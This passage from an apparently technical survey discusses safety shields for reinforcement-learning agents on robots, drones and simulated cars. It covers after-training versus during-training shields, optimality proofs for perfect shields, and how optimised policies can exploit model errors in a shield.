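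*Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (Kim, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where adding a shield after training worked well. The four-legged robot leads a person by a rigid harness. The shield predicts where the robot and the person will be after the next step, and blocks actions that could make either of them hit something. In simulation, adding the shield only at test time raised the share of collision-free episodes from 32% to 92% with ideal sensors, and from 52% to 72% with noisy sensors.

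Training with a weaker shield, which made risky actions less likely without ruling them out, increased the second figure to 84%. Training with the full shield failed altogether, probably because the agent could not explore enough. But these comparisons are rough. All the rates are multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 test episodes per setting. If so, 72% and 84% differ by only three episodes. The unshielded policy also did better with noisy sensors than with ideal ones, which suggests that chance in training had a large effect.

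A shield added late can also make movements jerky if the policy keeps proposing a forbidden action and the shield keeps correcting it. In the drone experiment, shielded training with the light penalty more than halved the rate at which the motor commands changed.

### A shield that costs no reward

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that keeping the shield on throughout need not lower the best performance the agent can reach, provided that the shield is perfect. They call an action safe if it cannot take the agent out of the winning region. A perfect shield $\phi$ replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged.

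The proof treats the shield as part of the environment. If $V(s')$ is the value of the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount, the best value in the shielded environment comes from the left side of

$$\sup_{a\in\mathcal A}\big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,\phi(s,a)]\big\}=\sup_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]\big\}.$$

The right side gives the best value for an agent that may choose only safe actions. The two sides are equal because the shield's outputs are exactly the safe actions. On the left, several proposals may lead to the same safe action, but this does not change the maximum. Since the same equation determines the best values in both problems, these values are identical.

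An algorithm that finds the best policy in ordinary environments can therefore find the best policy in the shielded environment, if it still explores enough. If the same shield stays on when the policy is used, that policy earns as much reward as the best policy that never causes harm.

A wrong model violates the assumption that the shield is perfect. If the stop-sign car's model overestimates the brakes, the shield lets some unsafe actions through, so the safety result no longer holds. If the model underestimates them, the car stays safe, but the shield changes some actions that were already safe. The left side then covers fewer actions than the right, and the best policy under the shield may earn less than the best safe policy.

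As with the grid-world shields, wrong probabilities do not matter if the model includes the right outcomes. But the theorem also requires the shield to stay fixed. In μlearning and the train example, the shield changes as observations arrive, which changes the environment the agent is learning in, so the convergence result can apply only after the last change.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two standard tasks, with five random seeds each. One shield simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car came to a safe stop. The agent with this shield had no violations in either task, and its final return matched or exceeded that of two unshielded agents. A faster shield that relied on a learned estimate of future safety had some violations, but fewer than the unshielded agents.

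These experiments do not test a wrong model, because the first shield's predictions came from the simulator itself. They also count violations only from when the agent begins to learn its task. Before that, the fallback policy learned by trial and error in the simulator, where it could fail without harm. It trained for two million steps, compared with at most 150,000 for the task.

### Learned shields on walking robots

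For robots with many joints, nobody can compute a perfect shield, so recent work trains an approximation. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a game in which two four-legged robots try to reach opposite ends of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Their method, S2C, first trains a shield against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the playing policy with this shield active and keeps the shield on when the trained policy is used.

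Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four methods that train without a shield, then added the same shield to those policies after training. The arrows in the table show its effect:

| Training method | Wins, equal roles | Safe games, equal roles | Wins, attack and defence | Safe games, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends after a violation | 56.0 → 51.3% | 84.2 → 87.6% | 68.1 → 46.0% | 69.7 → 69.1% |
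| Penalty for violations | 52.8 → 53.5% | 75.9 → 89.2% | 51.4 → 41.6% | 68.9 → 76.6% |
| Cost limit, CPO algorithm | 37.6 → 40.5% | 65.3 → 84.3% | 22.3 → 30.6% | 46.9 → 71.4% |
| Cost limit, adaptive penalty | 37.2 → 44.6% | 69.1 → 91.5% | 63.0 → 49.5% | 67.6 → 75.7% |

The late shield made nearly all the policies safer, but in the game with separate attacking and defending roles, three of the four won less often with it. They kept proposing actions that the shield had to correct, whereas S2C had learned tactics that worked with the shield.

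Even S2C broke a safety rule in 10% to 12% of simulated games. Wu and colleagues prove that perfect shields would preserve the best safe strategies in such games, but leave guarantees for imperfect shields as an open question. On a real robot playing against a person, S2C completed its task in 7 of 10 rounds in each role. It was safe in 8 rounds as attacker and 9 as defender. The best alternative was safe in 6 and 8, a difference that could be due to chance. The other methods ran without a shield, so these trials did not test how a late shield performs on a real robot.

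Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a neural network to correct actions directly. If the policy proposes $a$, the network learns to output an action $a'$ that makes

$$\|a'-a\|^2+\lambda\max\{0,\;Q_h(s,a')+\delta\}$$

as small as possible. Here $Q_h$ is a learned estimate of the worst future harm, which is positive if a violation is coming, and $\delta$ is a safety margin. The first term keeps the correction small. The second has a large weight $\lambda$ and penalises actions that look unsafe. If every action looks unsafe, it still favours the least harmful one. In one test, a humanoid robot received a hard push and fell away from a protected area that represented a person.

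In simulation, the humanoid with the FAITH shield stayed out of the protected areas in 99.95% of 4,096 walks, compared with 80.37% without a shield, and kept 97% of the unshielded return. Simpler shields based on a reduced model of the robot were equally safe at their strictest settings but had lower returns. When the humanoid was pushed, it stayed safe in 85.5% of runs with FAITH and 84.5% with the best simpler shield, a difference too small to rank the two.

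Zhang and colleagues also measured how training through the shield helps the agent. In a task where a simulated car drives in a circle, FAITH had a return of 19.2 and no violations. When the policy's training did not account for the shield's corrections, the return fell to 9.0 and about 1.6% of runs were unsafe.

Like Oh and colleagues, they show that a perfect shield preserves the best safe return. But they state that their learned shield only approximates a perfect one, so the result guarantees nothing about the robot in use. The shield is imperfect because the estimate $Q_h$ discounts distant harm, $\lambda$ is finite and both networks make errors. The evidence is experimental, as it is for the shields that work on latent states, and the tests on a real humanoid were demonstrations without safety statistics.

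### Driving at the edge of the allowed set

Most of these experiments support training with the shield and keeping it in use afterwards. But if the simulator and the shield share a wrong model, good training can make the error more dangerous. The experiments don't test this argument, because none of them compares well-optimised and more cautious policies under the same wrong shield.

Every second on the road reduces the reward, so the best policy for the shielded stop-sign car accelerates for as long as the shield allows and brakes at the last permitted moment. Suppose the shield and the simulator both assume that the brakes slow the car at 6 m/s², and the car reaches 11 m/s with 10.08 metres left. In the simulator, it stops at the line. If the real brakes deliver only 5.9 m/s², it crosses the line at about 1.4 m/s, although the model overestimates braking by less than 2%. A policy that started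 braking from the same speed 5 metres earlier would stop in time even if the brakes delivered just over 4 m/s².

A cautious driver might come this close to the limit once in a thousand drives, while the optimised policy does so on every drive. If a shield is too strict in some states and too loose in others, optimisation tends to lead the agent to the loose states, where it has more freedom. Simulated training cannot reveal the mistake, because the simulator's brakes match the shield's assumption, but on a real road the car would pass the sign.

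Kim and colleagues report a related result that does not test this argument. When they changed the model of how a person follows the guide robot between training and testing, the reward fell by 21% to 28%. This suggests that policies can become fitted to the model they train with, but the experiment did not measure safety.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues moved their policies from a simulator to a real drone, again on a path that reached beyond the permitted area. They fitted the shield's model to data that they had to collect from the drone without a shield. The largest prediction error was 0.127, but because there were many outliers, they set the shield's error bound at only 0.052. The shield's guarantee did not strictly apply, because it requires every error to stay within the bound. Shielded training raised the return by up to 20% compared with an agent trained without a shield or penalty,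 but they did not report how often the real drone left the permitted area.

One remedy is to vary the simulator while keeping the shield fixed. If the simulated brakes deliver from 4 to 6 m/s² while the shield assumes 6, the car sometimes passes the simulated sign. With a large enough penalty for doing so, it learns to brake earlier than the shield requires. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied their simulator in a similar way before the real flights. In *CBF-RL*, the policy trained with both a shield and a safety reward lost the least performance when the dynamics were disturbed. But this training prepares the policy only for the range of errors the engineers chose to simulate. A car trained with braking of 4 to 6 m/s² may still pass the sign if ice reduces its braking to 3 m/s².
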